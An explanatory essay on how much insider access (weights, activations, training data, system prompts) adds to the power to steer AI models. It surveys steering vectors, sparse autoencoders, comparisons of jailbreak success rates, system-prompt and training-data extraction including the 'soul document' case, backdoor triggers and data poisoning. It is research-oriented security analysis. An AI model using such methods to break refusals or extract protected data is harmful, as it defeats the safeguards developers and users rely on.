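# Insider knowledge and the power to steer AI models

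## Insiders, access and what it means to steer a model

Insiders at an AI company are the people whose job or contract gives them access to its systems or special knowledge of them. They include the engineers who train a model, the contractors who write examples for it to imitate, and the staff who run it for customers. They can do things to a model that a customer cannot. An engineer may be able to read the numbers that make up the model or change its training material. A product manager may be able to rewrite the instructions that precede every conversation, and many employees have used the model for longer than anyone outside. Privileges that sound impressive may not bring much control over the model's behaviour, and some may give insiders little that a patient outsider could not get by typing prompts.

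### How a model is made and run

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Nobody writes its rules by hand. It consists of layers of simple calculating units, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength called a weight. Whenever the model gets a training example wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights determine how the model turns input into output, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it.

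The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages, from gathering data to updating a finished product. At each stage, a person can read and change different things.

Teams begin by collecting text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filtering out duplicates and harmful passages. Team members can read, add to and delete from this collection. Outsiders can rarely read it because many developers publish little about their data, though anyone with a website may unknowingly contribute a small part of it.

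Pretraining then runs this material through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The engineers in charge can read the weights as they form and change the training code or the mix of data. But a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, so even a very privileged employee is unlikely to get a second pretraining run just to test an idea.

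Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It turns a pretrained model into one that answers questions helpfully and refuses some of them. This stage takes less computing power than pretraining but a lot of human labour, so it involves many more people. A contractor who writes sample answers or scores the model's attempts changes the weights indirectly, and may never be able to read them. Customers can sometimes do the same, as when OpenAI let them fine-tune GPT-5 without giving them its weights.

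The finished model goes into a larger product, with a chat window, filters and often tools such as web search. The business that offers the product, called the operator, can write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The operator may not be the model's developer. For example, a shop that builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model can read and change the system prompt but cannot see the weights. Its employees are therefore insiders to the system prompt but outsiders to the model itself, while shoppers normally cannot see the system prompt or the weights.

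The computer turns a user's message into numbers and passes them through the network, where each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. The activations are specific to that message, whereas the weights stay the same from one user to the next. Staff who run the model on machines they control can record and overwrite the activations, but a user can change only the message.

Insiders also get access to new models before the public does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, and that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Some employees also work with helpful-only versions, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. An insider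 and a customer discussing "the model" may therefore mean different ones.

### Steering, white-box access and black-box access

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which describes IBM Research's steering software, defines steering as "any lightweight, deliberate control of the model's behavior". "Lightweight" suits a researcher with a laptop better than an insider, because the insider may have a whole training run to work with. In the wider sense, steering means deliberately changing what a model does by prompting it, training it or altering its internal state.

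The IBM group sorts methods by where in the model they act. Some change the input by rewording the prompt. Others change the weights, usually by fine-tuning. A third kind leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs, for instance by adding a steering vector, a direction that makes some behaviour more or less likely. The last kind changes how the software picks words from the model's predictions. New weights last until somebody replaces them, while a change to the activations stops as soon as the software that makes it stops running.

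Every user can reach a model's input, but reaching the rest of the model takes some degree of white-box access, the ability to read, and often change, its weights and activations. Black-box access is only the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Security researchers tend to define both terms by knowledge instead. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019), for example, defines white-box as complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. The two definitions usually apply to the same people, but a person can know a system thoroughly and have no access to it.

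The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chat apps and services that let customers fine-tune, to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and modify. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 fall towards the open end because anyone can download their weights. A student who downloads either model has white-box access without having worked for the developer.

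So some insiders lack white-box access, and some outsiders have it. Many employees have only black-box access to their own company's model. Where the weights are public, the developer's staff differ from a student who downloads them mostly in knowing the training data and code, and only they can change the copy that other people use.

### Permission, secrets and understanding

Three sources of power hide behind the word "insider", and they respond to different remedies.

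Permission is the ability to make a change because the organisation's systems allow it. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for San Francisco's telecommunications department, had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites him as an example of authorised access, and lists the denial of administrative control over parts of a city's network among the harms insiders have done. At an AI company, the equivalent might be the right to edit a system prompt. The editor needs no particular insight into the model, and loses the power when an administrator withdraws the right.

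A secret, in the strict sense, is a fact that gives power to whoever knows it. Suppose somebody has planted a backdoor in a model, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger phrase is present. The phrase is a secret in this sense, because if its owner tells it to a stranger, the stranger can trigger the same behaviour through an ordinary chat window, without anyone's permission.

Understanding a model means knowing how it tends to respond, and why, well enough to predict what a new intervention will do. That is harder to hand over than permission, and an experiment by Miehling and colleagues shows the difference. They used a technique that makes a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, give extra weight to chosen words in the prompt, in this case the instructions it was supposed to follow. They varied the technique's strength from 5 to 30 and got the best results at around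 10 to 15. Above that range, the quality of the answers fell further, and so did the model's obedience to the emphasised instructions. Anyone with access to the model's activations could have changed the strength, but finding the best range took trials.

That is one technique on one small model, and the trials were not hard to run. But because such trials are easy, a person with permission to run them can often gain understanding with little effort, in a way that a person without permission cannot. Permission and understanding are distinct, but people who have the first tend to have the second.

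Weights are easier to protect than know-how. A company can centralise weights on secured servers, according to the American research institute RAND, but algorithmic insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. RAND mainly means techniques for training models with less computing power. These are valuable, as the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Knowing how to train a model efficiently is different from knowing how to steer one, but employees retain both kinds of knowledge when they leave, even after the company closes their accounts.

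Insiders' understanding of a model is also limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as "poorly understood", and that applies to the people who build them. An engineer who can read every weight in a model often still has to run it to find out what it will do, whereas a bank's engineer can, in principle, predict what the bank's system will do next by reading its source code.

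### Official definitions of an insider

American government documents differ on whether the definition of an insider includes understanding. The *National Insider Threat Policy* of 2012, which governs federal agencies that handle classified information, defines an insider by permission alone, as "Any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource". The threat is that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security.

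The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises organisations on protecting critical infrastructure, defines insiders more broadly. Its *Defining Insider Threats* covers anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources". The examples it gives fit the division above quite well: a person with a badge or a network account, a product developer who knows the secrets that give the product its value, and someone who knows the organisation's strengths and weaknesses. The words "or had" bring in former employees, who still have their knowledge after losing permission. CISA's *Insider Threats 101* (2024) similarly describes the danger as the use of "authorized access or special understanding of an organization" to harm it.

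CISA's definition lists special understanding as an alternative to access. In summarising these definitions, Pistillo and colleagues, at Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, count special understanding as a form of authorised access. This makes a rule easier to draft, because one word covers both, but harder to enforce. A policy that restricts access should then also restrict understanding, which no login system can do.

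A second mismatch concerns who is harmed. CISA's definitions cover harm to the organisation, and the 2012 policy covers harm to the United States. A manager who quietly has a model favour the company's own products harms customers and may help the organisation. That manager has steered a model from the inside but may not be an "insider threat" under either wording. The newest official guidance, CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* as revised on 9 September 2026, does not appear to address this problem, judging by press coverage. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new material on AI deals with its use to manipulate or deceive and does not assess its role in insider incidents more broadly.

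### Kerckhoffs's principle, and why a model has no separate key

Cryptographers have long tried to design systems that stay secure even when an adversary knows how they work. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, the second of which was that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". In the modern version, security must rest on the choice of key alone, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*).

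A cipher's key is more practical to keep secret than its design, which passes through many hands and is slow to replace. The key can be short, known to few people and easy to change after a leak. Relying on the key's secrecy also helps guard against insiders, because an engineer who knows everything about the cipher but doesn't have the key can read the messages no better than a stranger.

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They say that anyone testing a defence should assume the attacker knows how it works, and may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and the attacker can't extract it by querying the system.

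A model's weights do badly on both tests for a key, even though they seem the natural candidate because developers of closed models guard them. Replacing them means another training run, at the cost already described. They may also be open to extraction. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) treats a network as a cipher with the weights as its key, and likens learning the weights to the way a codebreaker feeds in chosen messages and studies what comes out. A good key should reveal nothing when it is used, but each answer from a model can reveal something about its weights, and the model has to give accurate answers to be useful. This does not mean that a customer could recover the weights of a large commercial model by chatting with it, and the paper describes real obstacles to extraction, including the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

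A more basic problem is that a model's weights are also its design. A cipher's key is an arbitrary string that can be replaced with another without affecting how the cipher works, but replacing a model's weights with random numbers destroys the model. The same weights hold its knowledge of French, its refusals and its weaknesses, and nobody can separate the part that should be secret and publish the rest.

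The defence in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) adds a secret key to an image-recognition system, using it to transform each picture before it enters the network. The method is public and only the key is hidden, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. Yet changing the key means retraining the network, so even a purpose-built key is tied to the weights. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) find parallels between the security field's case for openness and the debate over transparent AI, but also important points at which AI systems pose different challenges from other security-critical systems. The lack of a clear line between design and key looks like one such difference. Asking who has the key is nearly enough for a cipher, but for a model one has to find out how much each piece of access or knowledge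 helps.

### Measuring the insider's advantage

The natural measure is a subtraction. Pick a behaviour that somebody wants from the model, and compare the chance of getting it with and without the inside help:

**Insider's advantage = chance of success with inside access or knowledge − chance of success without it**

Suppose an insider who has read the system prompt gets the chosen behaviour in 80% of attempts, and an equally skilled outsider who has not read it gets the behaviour in 65%. The insider's advantage is 15 percentage points. Someone who heard only the 80% figure would conclude that the system prompt was a powerful secret, even though a skilled outsider could achieve most of that success without it. A weaker attack can also give the insider a larger advantage. If the insider succeeded in 20% of attempts and the outsider in 1%, the advantage would be 19 points.

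A small insider advantage does not show that a model is safe. In the first example, outsiders succeed in steering the model about two times in three, so the model is the owner's main problem and the staff are a secondary one.

The subtraction is meaningful only if both people have the same model, target and number of attempts. They also need similar skill, or the result will measure talent rather than access. The choice of outsider matters too, since an insider who looks formidable next to a casual user may look ordinary next to a professional attacker.

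Similar measures are already in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses judging open-weight releases by their "marginal risk", meaning how much they add to the risk society already faces from existing models and other technologies. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies report how much their internal models help with dangerous tasks compared with public ones, reasoning that a malicious employee gains little from a model no better than what everyone has. Both measure how much a model adds to a person's power to do harm in the world, whereas the insider's advantage measures how much more power over the model a person gets from their position.

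Success rates don't measure how many conversations an attempt to steer a model affects. An outsider's prompt typically changes one conversation, while an insider's edit to a system prompt changes every conversation that uses it, yet both can have the same success rate.

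## What access to weights and activations adds

Researchers have compared white-box methods with ordinary prompting, mostly on small open models. Retraining a model gives someone a great deal of power over it. Reading and overwriting activations give less than one might expect, and in several tests they did no better than a well-written prompt.

### How a steering vector works

The activations at one layer form a list of numbers, typically several thousand long, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Steering vectors rely on the assumption that a concept such as politeness corresponds to a direction in this space, so that moving the point in that direction makes the output more polite.

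To find the direction, a person writes two sets of prompts that differ mainly in the concept, such as polite messages and rude ones. They run both sets through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer, and average each set. Subtracting the rude average from the polite average gives the steering vector, v. When the model processes a new prompt, the software replaces the activation h at that layer with h + αv. α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the concept.

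Suppose a layer had only two activations, and that the polite messages averaged (3, 1) and the rude ones (1, 1). Then:

v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

If a new prompt produces h = (0.5, 2), steering with α = 1.5 gives:

h + αv = (0.5, 2) + 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3.5, 2)

The first number has moved from below the rude set's average to a little above the polite set's. The second number, which did not differ between the two sets, has not changed.

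With α = 10, the result would be (20.5, 2), and the first number would be almost seven times the polite average. The later layers were not trained on values like that, and the text they produce becomes incoherent. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), strong steering of the open model Qwen3.5-27B led to repeated markers or near-empty text instead of an answer. At α = 3, one reply opened with the same marker four times.

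The right strength also varies from model to model. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers models towards or away from flattering agreement with the user, tried strengths of up to 5,000 on a Gemma model but only up to 500 on a Qwen model, because Qwen's activations were smaller. It chose among these strengths using half of the questions and tested on most of the other half.

Even at a sensible strength, a steering vector can work unevenly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which a vector had a strong effect on some prompts, no effect on others and the opposite of the intended effect on still others. Vectors also tended to work poorly on prompts that differed from the ones used to make them, sometimes even when only the wording differed. So an insider who builds a vector from a few dozen prompts can't be confident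 about how it will affect a million customers' conversations.

### Steering against prompting: AxBench

Steering vectors require white-box access to a model, while anyone who can send it text can steer it by prompting. To find out which works better, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the main steering methods, including prompting, on two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts. The model had to answer an ordinary instruction while working in a possibly unrelated concept. For example, it might have to mention the Golden Gate Bridge while giving cooking advice.

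An AI judge then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read as fluent English (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

**Score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)**

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. An answer that talks about the bridge but leaves out the recipe therefore scores zero. This matters for steering vectors because Wu and colleagues found that raising α steadily lowered the marks for following instructions.

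For the prompting method, another language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept. It beat every internal method in the comparison:

| Method | What it changes | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through small trained edits | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Weights, through small trained additions | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.543 |
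| Difference in means | Activations, along the vector described above | 0.239 |

The simple steering vector scored about a quarter as high as the prompt. Insiders can use prompts too, so white-box access didn't make them worse off, but the simple vector gave them no useful advantage on this task.

Prompting has an advantage over steering vectors because developers train models heavily to follow instructions. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025), a later blog post by AxBench's lead author, makes this point and also disputes the common claim that steering vectors take much less computation. Once a conversation runs to a few thousand words, even a long steering instruction adds well under 1% to the computation. Although the training favors prompting, this is still the right comparison for measuring an insider's advantage, because outsiders benefit from that training too.

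The case for internal steering is stronger when someone else is trying to undo it. Users can sometimes talk a model out of its system prompt. The same post describes a trained steering method that kept a concept out of the model's answers even under attacks that defeated a written instruction to avoid it. An insider who wants a behaviour to survive hostile users might therefore prefer to steer the activations, even if a prompt works as well with cooperative users.

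AxBench's headline result is also out of date. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes an activation method designed to mimic what a prompt does inside the model. The method set the best score yet on two parts of AxBench, one for each Gemma model, and beat prompting on both. In separate tests, models followed instructions more accurately with a prompt and activation steering than with the prompt alone, although some became less coherent. Combining the two requires white-box access, so insiders have a modest advantage here.

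There are reasons to be cautious about all of these scores. The AI judge tends to favour longer answers, as *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) points out. A more serious problem is the choice of concepts, which *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises as often very fine-grained. That paper considers it an open question whether anyone can control a model's behaviour systematically. Getting a model to mention a bridge is quite different from giving it a lasting bias towards its maker's products, and a dishonest insider would presumably care more about creating that bias.

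### Sparse autoencoders

Making a steering vector by subtraction requires knowing in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding the concepts a model already uses. Single activations are hard to interpret because a model represents far more concepts than it has activations, so the same activation may rise for baseball, legal Latin and the colour green.

The autoencoder is a small second network. Its first half converts each list of activations into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Its second half tries to rebuild the original activations from the few values that are not. Training minimises a combination of two quantities:

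**Loss = reconstruction error + λ × amount of feature activity**

A larger λ leaves fewer features active at once. Each feature may then represent a single recognisable thing, such as baseball. Each feature also has its own direction in activation space, which can be used directly as a steering vector.

The features come without names, so another language model usually reads the passages that activate each feature most and writes a label for it. In AxBench, steering with features labelled this way scored 0.165, lower even than steering with the difference in means.

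Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result understates how well the method works, partly because of the labels. In their study, published in May 2026, they used labels chosen by people. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag their posts by topic, and ran the posts through Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, they measured what share of each post activated it, then found the tag whose posts the feature picked out most reliably. They labeled a feature "baseball", for example, if it was active in posts with that tag and inactive elsewhere.

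They also selected features more strictly. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features that had little measurable effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They tuned α separately for each feature, whereas they say AxBench used one value for all of them.

With these changes, the features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still did best overall, but the gap between features and prompts mostly disappeared in the marks for including the concept. The features put baseball into the answers, so most of the marks they lost must have been for fluency or following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think this makes it less useful in real products.

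It is harder to say how much of the improvement is real. The LoRA score came from AxBench's own concepts, whereas the new features were tested on popular forum topics. Prompting also did better on those topics than it had before, which suggests that the test was easier. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels can't be the whole explanation, because the features closed most of their gap with prompting on the concept scores. This seems a fair reply to the claim that the features don't work, but it doesn't show that they are now as good as LoRA on the same concepts.

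In their rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen got much better control of Gemma without retraining it or having more access to it than Wu and colleagues did. They mainly improved the match between features and names. Some of AxBench's low score therefore came from people steering with the wrong feature, or steering too strongly with the right one. White-box access lets a person adjust thousands of features, but they still need to learn what those features do.

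### Whether understandable features steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features people understand best are also the best for steering in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, a paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three open models, varying the autoencoders' design and how many features could be active at once.

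To measure interpretability, they had an AI judge read passages that activated a feature, write a description of it, and then use the description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. They measured steering with AxBench's scoring. Then, for each of the 4,005 possible pairs of autoencoders, they checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better.

Kendall's τb is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair and 0 if there is no relationship. Here it was 0.298, so the two rankings agreed on roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest in the autoencoders with the fewest active features and disappeared in those with many.

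Wang and colleagues then selected features without considering their meaning. They amplified each feature and measured how much this changed the model's confidence about the next word. Choosing features that changed it a lot raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328. Among these features, the link between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

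Jørgensen and Hansen chose features largely by meaning and steered well with them, and performance fell only modestly when they dropped their check on a feature's effect on the output. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result from Wang and colleagues, who ranked whole autoencoders by average interpretability. An autoencoder whose features are clear on average may still have few that steer. The interpretability measure also covers only what activates a feature, and a label that describes this accurately can still be a poor guide to what happens when someone amplifies the feature.

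*From Input to Output* (2026) tries to repair this by describing both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. Across 500 pairs of features and concepts, selecting features with these double descriptions improved results by 23.2% over no selection. Judging by its figures, an older filter that looks only at a feature's effect on the output did slightly worse than no filter. The same filter had raised scores by 70% or more in the tests by Wang and colleagues, so methods for picking good features evidently don't transfer very reliably from one experiment to the next.

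### Reading activations to predict behaviour

An insider may want to read activations without changing anything, hoping to understand why a model does what it does. Prediction is a reasonable test of that understanding, because someone who knows why a model made a mistake should be able to tell which change to the prompt would prevent it.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from thousands of odd behaviours that AI agents found in open models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B read a short piece of code with two parameters called "max" and "min", and in 26 of 30 attempts it misstated the range of numbers the code could produce. When the investigating agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled it.

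In the test, Claude Opus 4.8 saw a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some trials it had only the conversation. In others it could also use one of three tools that read the activations of the model whose behaviour it was predicting. The tools were a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, an "activation oracle" (a model trained to answer questions about activations), and a program that describes each activation in ordinary sentences.

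None of the tools improved the predictions on either Gemma-3-27B or the smaller Qwen3-8B. This was also true when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions, and after Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent spend a night looking for better ways to use the tools. Reading activations added almost nothing to the insider's advantage.

The tools' output usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For the edits that did change the behaviour, the program that writes descriptions produced an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. Similar tools have helped investigators with models that researchers had given a hidden quirk, such as those in the AuditBench collection. A planted quirk often appears in the activations as a concept that is out of place, which doesn't happen when a model is merely confused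 by a parameter name.

This result has two limits. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read the activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment itself. They also admit that their test is a stand-in for harder problems. People most want these tools for questions that no edited prompt can settle, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. The tools could be more useful there, although their failure on questions with checkable answers is not encouraging.

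Karvonen and colleagues obtained the right answers by editing the prompt, running the model again and counting the results. A patient outsider can do the same through a chat window, and a full automated investigation of one behaviour cost about one or two dollars. Models trained on the results of such experiments got better at predicting their own behaviour in new cases. So records of what a model does under varied prompts were more informative than its activations, and black-box access is enough to collect them.

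### Retraining without understanding

Fine-tuning requires much less of the person doing it. They collect examples of the behaviour they want and start the training program. They don't have to find a direction, choose a feature, or know which layer, if any, handles politeness. LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, scored 0.615 in AxBench, against 0.239 for the difference in means.

Fine-tuning can also change more than a simple steering vector, which pushes the activations in one direction whatever the prompt. It can teach a model to respond differently to different prompts, and can alter its tone, skills and opinions in the same run. Any copy of the fine-tuned weights includes these changes. Someone who has a model's weights can generally undo its refusal training by training it further.

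Fine-tuning needs examples, computing power and time, and it may cause side effects that the person doesn't intend or notice. Someone without insight into the model can still try it, but the result is harder to predict. Jørgensen and Hansen judged the added risk from their feature-steering method "insignificant" compared with the risk from ordinary fine-tuning, which seems right given how the two methods compare in power and ease.

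The ability to fine-tune a model depends mostly on having permission or a copy of the weights, and only a little on understanding the model. An engineer who is allowed to start training runs on the company's model can fine-tune it, and so can a thief who copies the weights. An interpretability researcher can't if they are able to read every activation but not to save new weights, even if nobody at the company knows the model better.

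### White-box attacks and query-only attacks

Researchers have measured one kind of steering, breaking through a model's refusals, with and without white-box access. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 272 studies of prompt security and ran 20 attacks under matched conditions. Sixteen needed only the ability to send queries, while the other four needed white-box access because they use a model's internal calculations to write a more effective prompt.

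On the same five open models, the query-only attacks produced harmful answers to 36.8% of requests on average, and the white-box attacks to about 42%. The attacks did not cause all of these answers, since the models answered 36% of the harmful requests without any attack. Counting only requests that a model handled safely before the attack, the rates were about 21% for query-only attacks and 22.5% for white-box attacks.

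Averages flatter neither group, because each includes some feeble attacks, and a determined attacker would use the best one available. These are the highest success rates that Hong and colleagues recorded for each model:

| Model | No attack | Best query-only attack | Best white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 71.0% | 81.1% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 52.0% | 85.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
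| Phi-4-instruct | 18.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 97.0% | 78.0% |

The attack with the highest average across the five models, 84.6%, used only queries. But a person with white-box access can use both query-only and white-box attacks. If they used whichever did better on each model, their average would be 90.6%, which is 6 percentage points higher than for someone limited to queries.

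That number is fragile because it rests on 100 requests per model and compares the best of 16 attacks in one column with the best of only four in the other. In three repeat runs, the leading query-only attack succeeded on every request to Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 90% in the main run. That difference alone would eliminate the white-box lead on that model. Still, it's hard to find a large white-box advantage anywhere in these results, mainly because the outsiders were already doing so well.

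Hong and colleagues call the types of access "distinct deployment threats, not simply stronger versions of public-API prompting", and regard two results as directly comparable only if the models and all the relevant settings match. For instance, query-only attacks succeeded less often on the six commercial models (26.5%) than on the five open ones (36.8%). The difference can't be attributed to the secrecy of the commercial models' weights, because those models also differ in size, safety training and how their providers run them.

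The comparison also leaves out the greatest power that comes with the weights, the ability to change the model itself. All four white-box attacks only produced better prompts. Their results suggest that seeing the model's internals helps someone write prompts a little. Someone who could fine-tune the model would have less need for a clever prompt.

### What published weights do to the insider's advantage

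When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can do everything described above, including making steering vectors, training autoencoders and fine-tuning their own copies. The insider's advantage from white-box access disappears. On the rough figures above, publishing a closed model's weights would raise an outsider's success rate at breaking its refusals from 84.6% to 90.6% and leave the insider's unchanged. Fine-tuning would probably raise the outsider's rate further.

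The experiments show how much outsiders can do. Google developed Gemma-2, but the AxBench team was mostly at Stanford University. Jørgensen and Hansen, who work at the Technical University of Denmark, developed their method on a single gaming graphics card. People can browse the smaller model's features without writing code on the public website Neuronpedia, which also has a steering tool.

Developers still control the copy their own customers use, and an outsider who fine-tunes a download affects only the people who use that download.

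Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with between 2 and 27 billion weights, because outsiders can study those. Staff at the leading companies probably work on far larger models, perhaps with unpublished tools. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports that steering vectors tend to work better as models grow, so results from small models may understate what overwriting activations can do in a large one. But prompting may also improve with size, and what matters here is how much more steering can do than prompting.

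Weights also reveal little about the data used to train them. Jørgensen and Hansen used autoencoders that Google had trained and published, and suspected that topics common in the training data were more likely to have their own features. They could only speculate, because Google had not disclosed whether the data included Stack Exchange. Someone with access to Google's training records could presumably have checked.

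## What knowledge and control of training data add

An employee with access to the training data may be able to read it, change it, or both. Reading the data gives the employee knowledge about the model, some of which outsiders can recover by prompting the model. Changing the data alters the trained weights, which gives the employee power over every copy of the model.

### What a reader of the data learns

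Fine-tuning data shows most directly what a developer tried to teach. Someone who can read the sample answers, refusals and scoring rules can often tell whether a behaviour was trained deliberately or arose by accident. Anthropic uses a long document, Claude's "constitution", in training to describe the character it wants the model to have. It gave a similar reason for publishing the document, which is that people can then see which of Claude's behaviours the company intended. It also warns that Claude may not always behave as the document describes, so readers still have to test the model to find out what it does.

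Reading the data can also show where coverage is thin. If a set of refusals contained thousands of examples in English and only a handful in Welsh, a reader would have good reason to test the model in Welsh. An outsider could find the same weakness by trying many languages, so inside knowledge mainly saves time here.

Training records also show which earlier model the developers started from and which models generated parts of the training data. This is harder to work out by chatting with the model.

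### Inferring what the data contains

In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested how much an outsider can learn about a model's training data without seeing it. They fine-tuned three open models on conversations between patients and doctors in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women. They then tried to recover that percentage from the fine-tuned models, whereas an employee with the data could get it by counting.

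In the black-box setting, the attacker had the model write thousands of medical conversations and counted the female patients. In the grey-box setting, the attacker still couldn't see the weights, but knew the base model, the training method and the size of the dataset, and had a separate collection of similar conversations. The attacker used these to train about 40 imitation models on conversations with known percentages of female patients and learn how the percentage affected the models' choice of words. A former employee might take roughly this much knowledge to a competitor.

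Some of the models had learned to write only the doctor's replies, and others the whole conversation. The table gives the average error in percentage points across the three percentages:

| Base model | Replies only, black-box | Replies only, grey-box | Whole conversation, black-box | Whole conversation, grey-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pythia | 26.8 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
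| Llama-3 | 14.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 13.3 points. Against models that wrote only replies, the black-box attacker did worse than that, and the grey-box attacker clearly beat it on two of the three models. Against models that wrote whole conversations, prompting alone was quite accurate and the extra knowledge didn't help, probably because most clues to a patient's gender are in the patient's own words.

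Huang and colleagues also used the black-box method to estimate the share of conversations about particular medical problems. Their estimates for mental and digestive disorders were within 4 percentage points of the true figures. For childbirth, which made up 10.6% of the data, they were off by 4.6 to 8 points. They suspect that safety training had made the base models less likely to write about the subject. An outsider could not easily have told which of these estimates to distrust.

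### Extracting the training text itself

Models can also reproduce individual training examples. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared the output of OLMo 2 with its training data, which its developers had published. They recovered a significant amount of fine-tuning data, much of it as near-copies. For example, the model reproduced one maths question with the same wording and correct answer but different wrong options. Software that looked only for matching text undercounted such cases at least tenfold.

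A competitor could train its own model on this kind of material. When Barbero and colleagues trained another model on what they had extracted, it recovered a meaningful part of the original's performance. Their method requires control over the formatting around a conversation, which users of closed models normally don't have, so it doesn't immediately work on those models.

In late 2025, Richard Weiss got a long training document out of a closed model, Claude Opus 4.5. He was extracting its system prompt on the day of its release when the model produced part of a supposed "soul overview". Models often invent such text, so Weiss regenerated the answer ten times. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), reports that the only difference was a missing parenthetical. The full document ran to about 14,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads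 and writes. It ranked the model's priorities and, according to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*, separated fixed behaviours from those that operators could adjust.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was real and that the company had trained Claude on it. She said most of the extractions were "pretty faithful" to the original and that Anthropic intended to release the full version. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 was over 35,000 tokens long (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Askell had said the text was still changing, so the difference in length doesn't show how much Weiss had missed.

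The insider's advantage here was mostly certainty. Willison saw the extracted text before Askell's statement but didn't report it because nobody had confirmed it. Anthropic staff who had read the original didn't need confirmation. The case also favoured outsiders, because a single coherent document is probably easier to recover than the contents of a huge collection. But the document doesn't show how many training examples cover each subject.

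### How many poisoned documents it takes

The main worry about people who can change the training data is data poisoning, which means planting examples to give the model a behaviour its developer did not intend. Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data. For a large model, even a tiny percentage is an impractical amount of text to plant.

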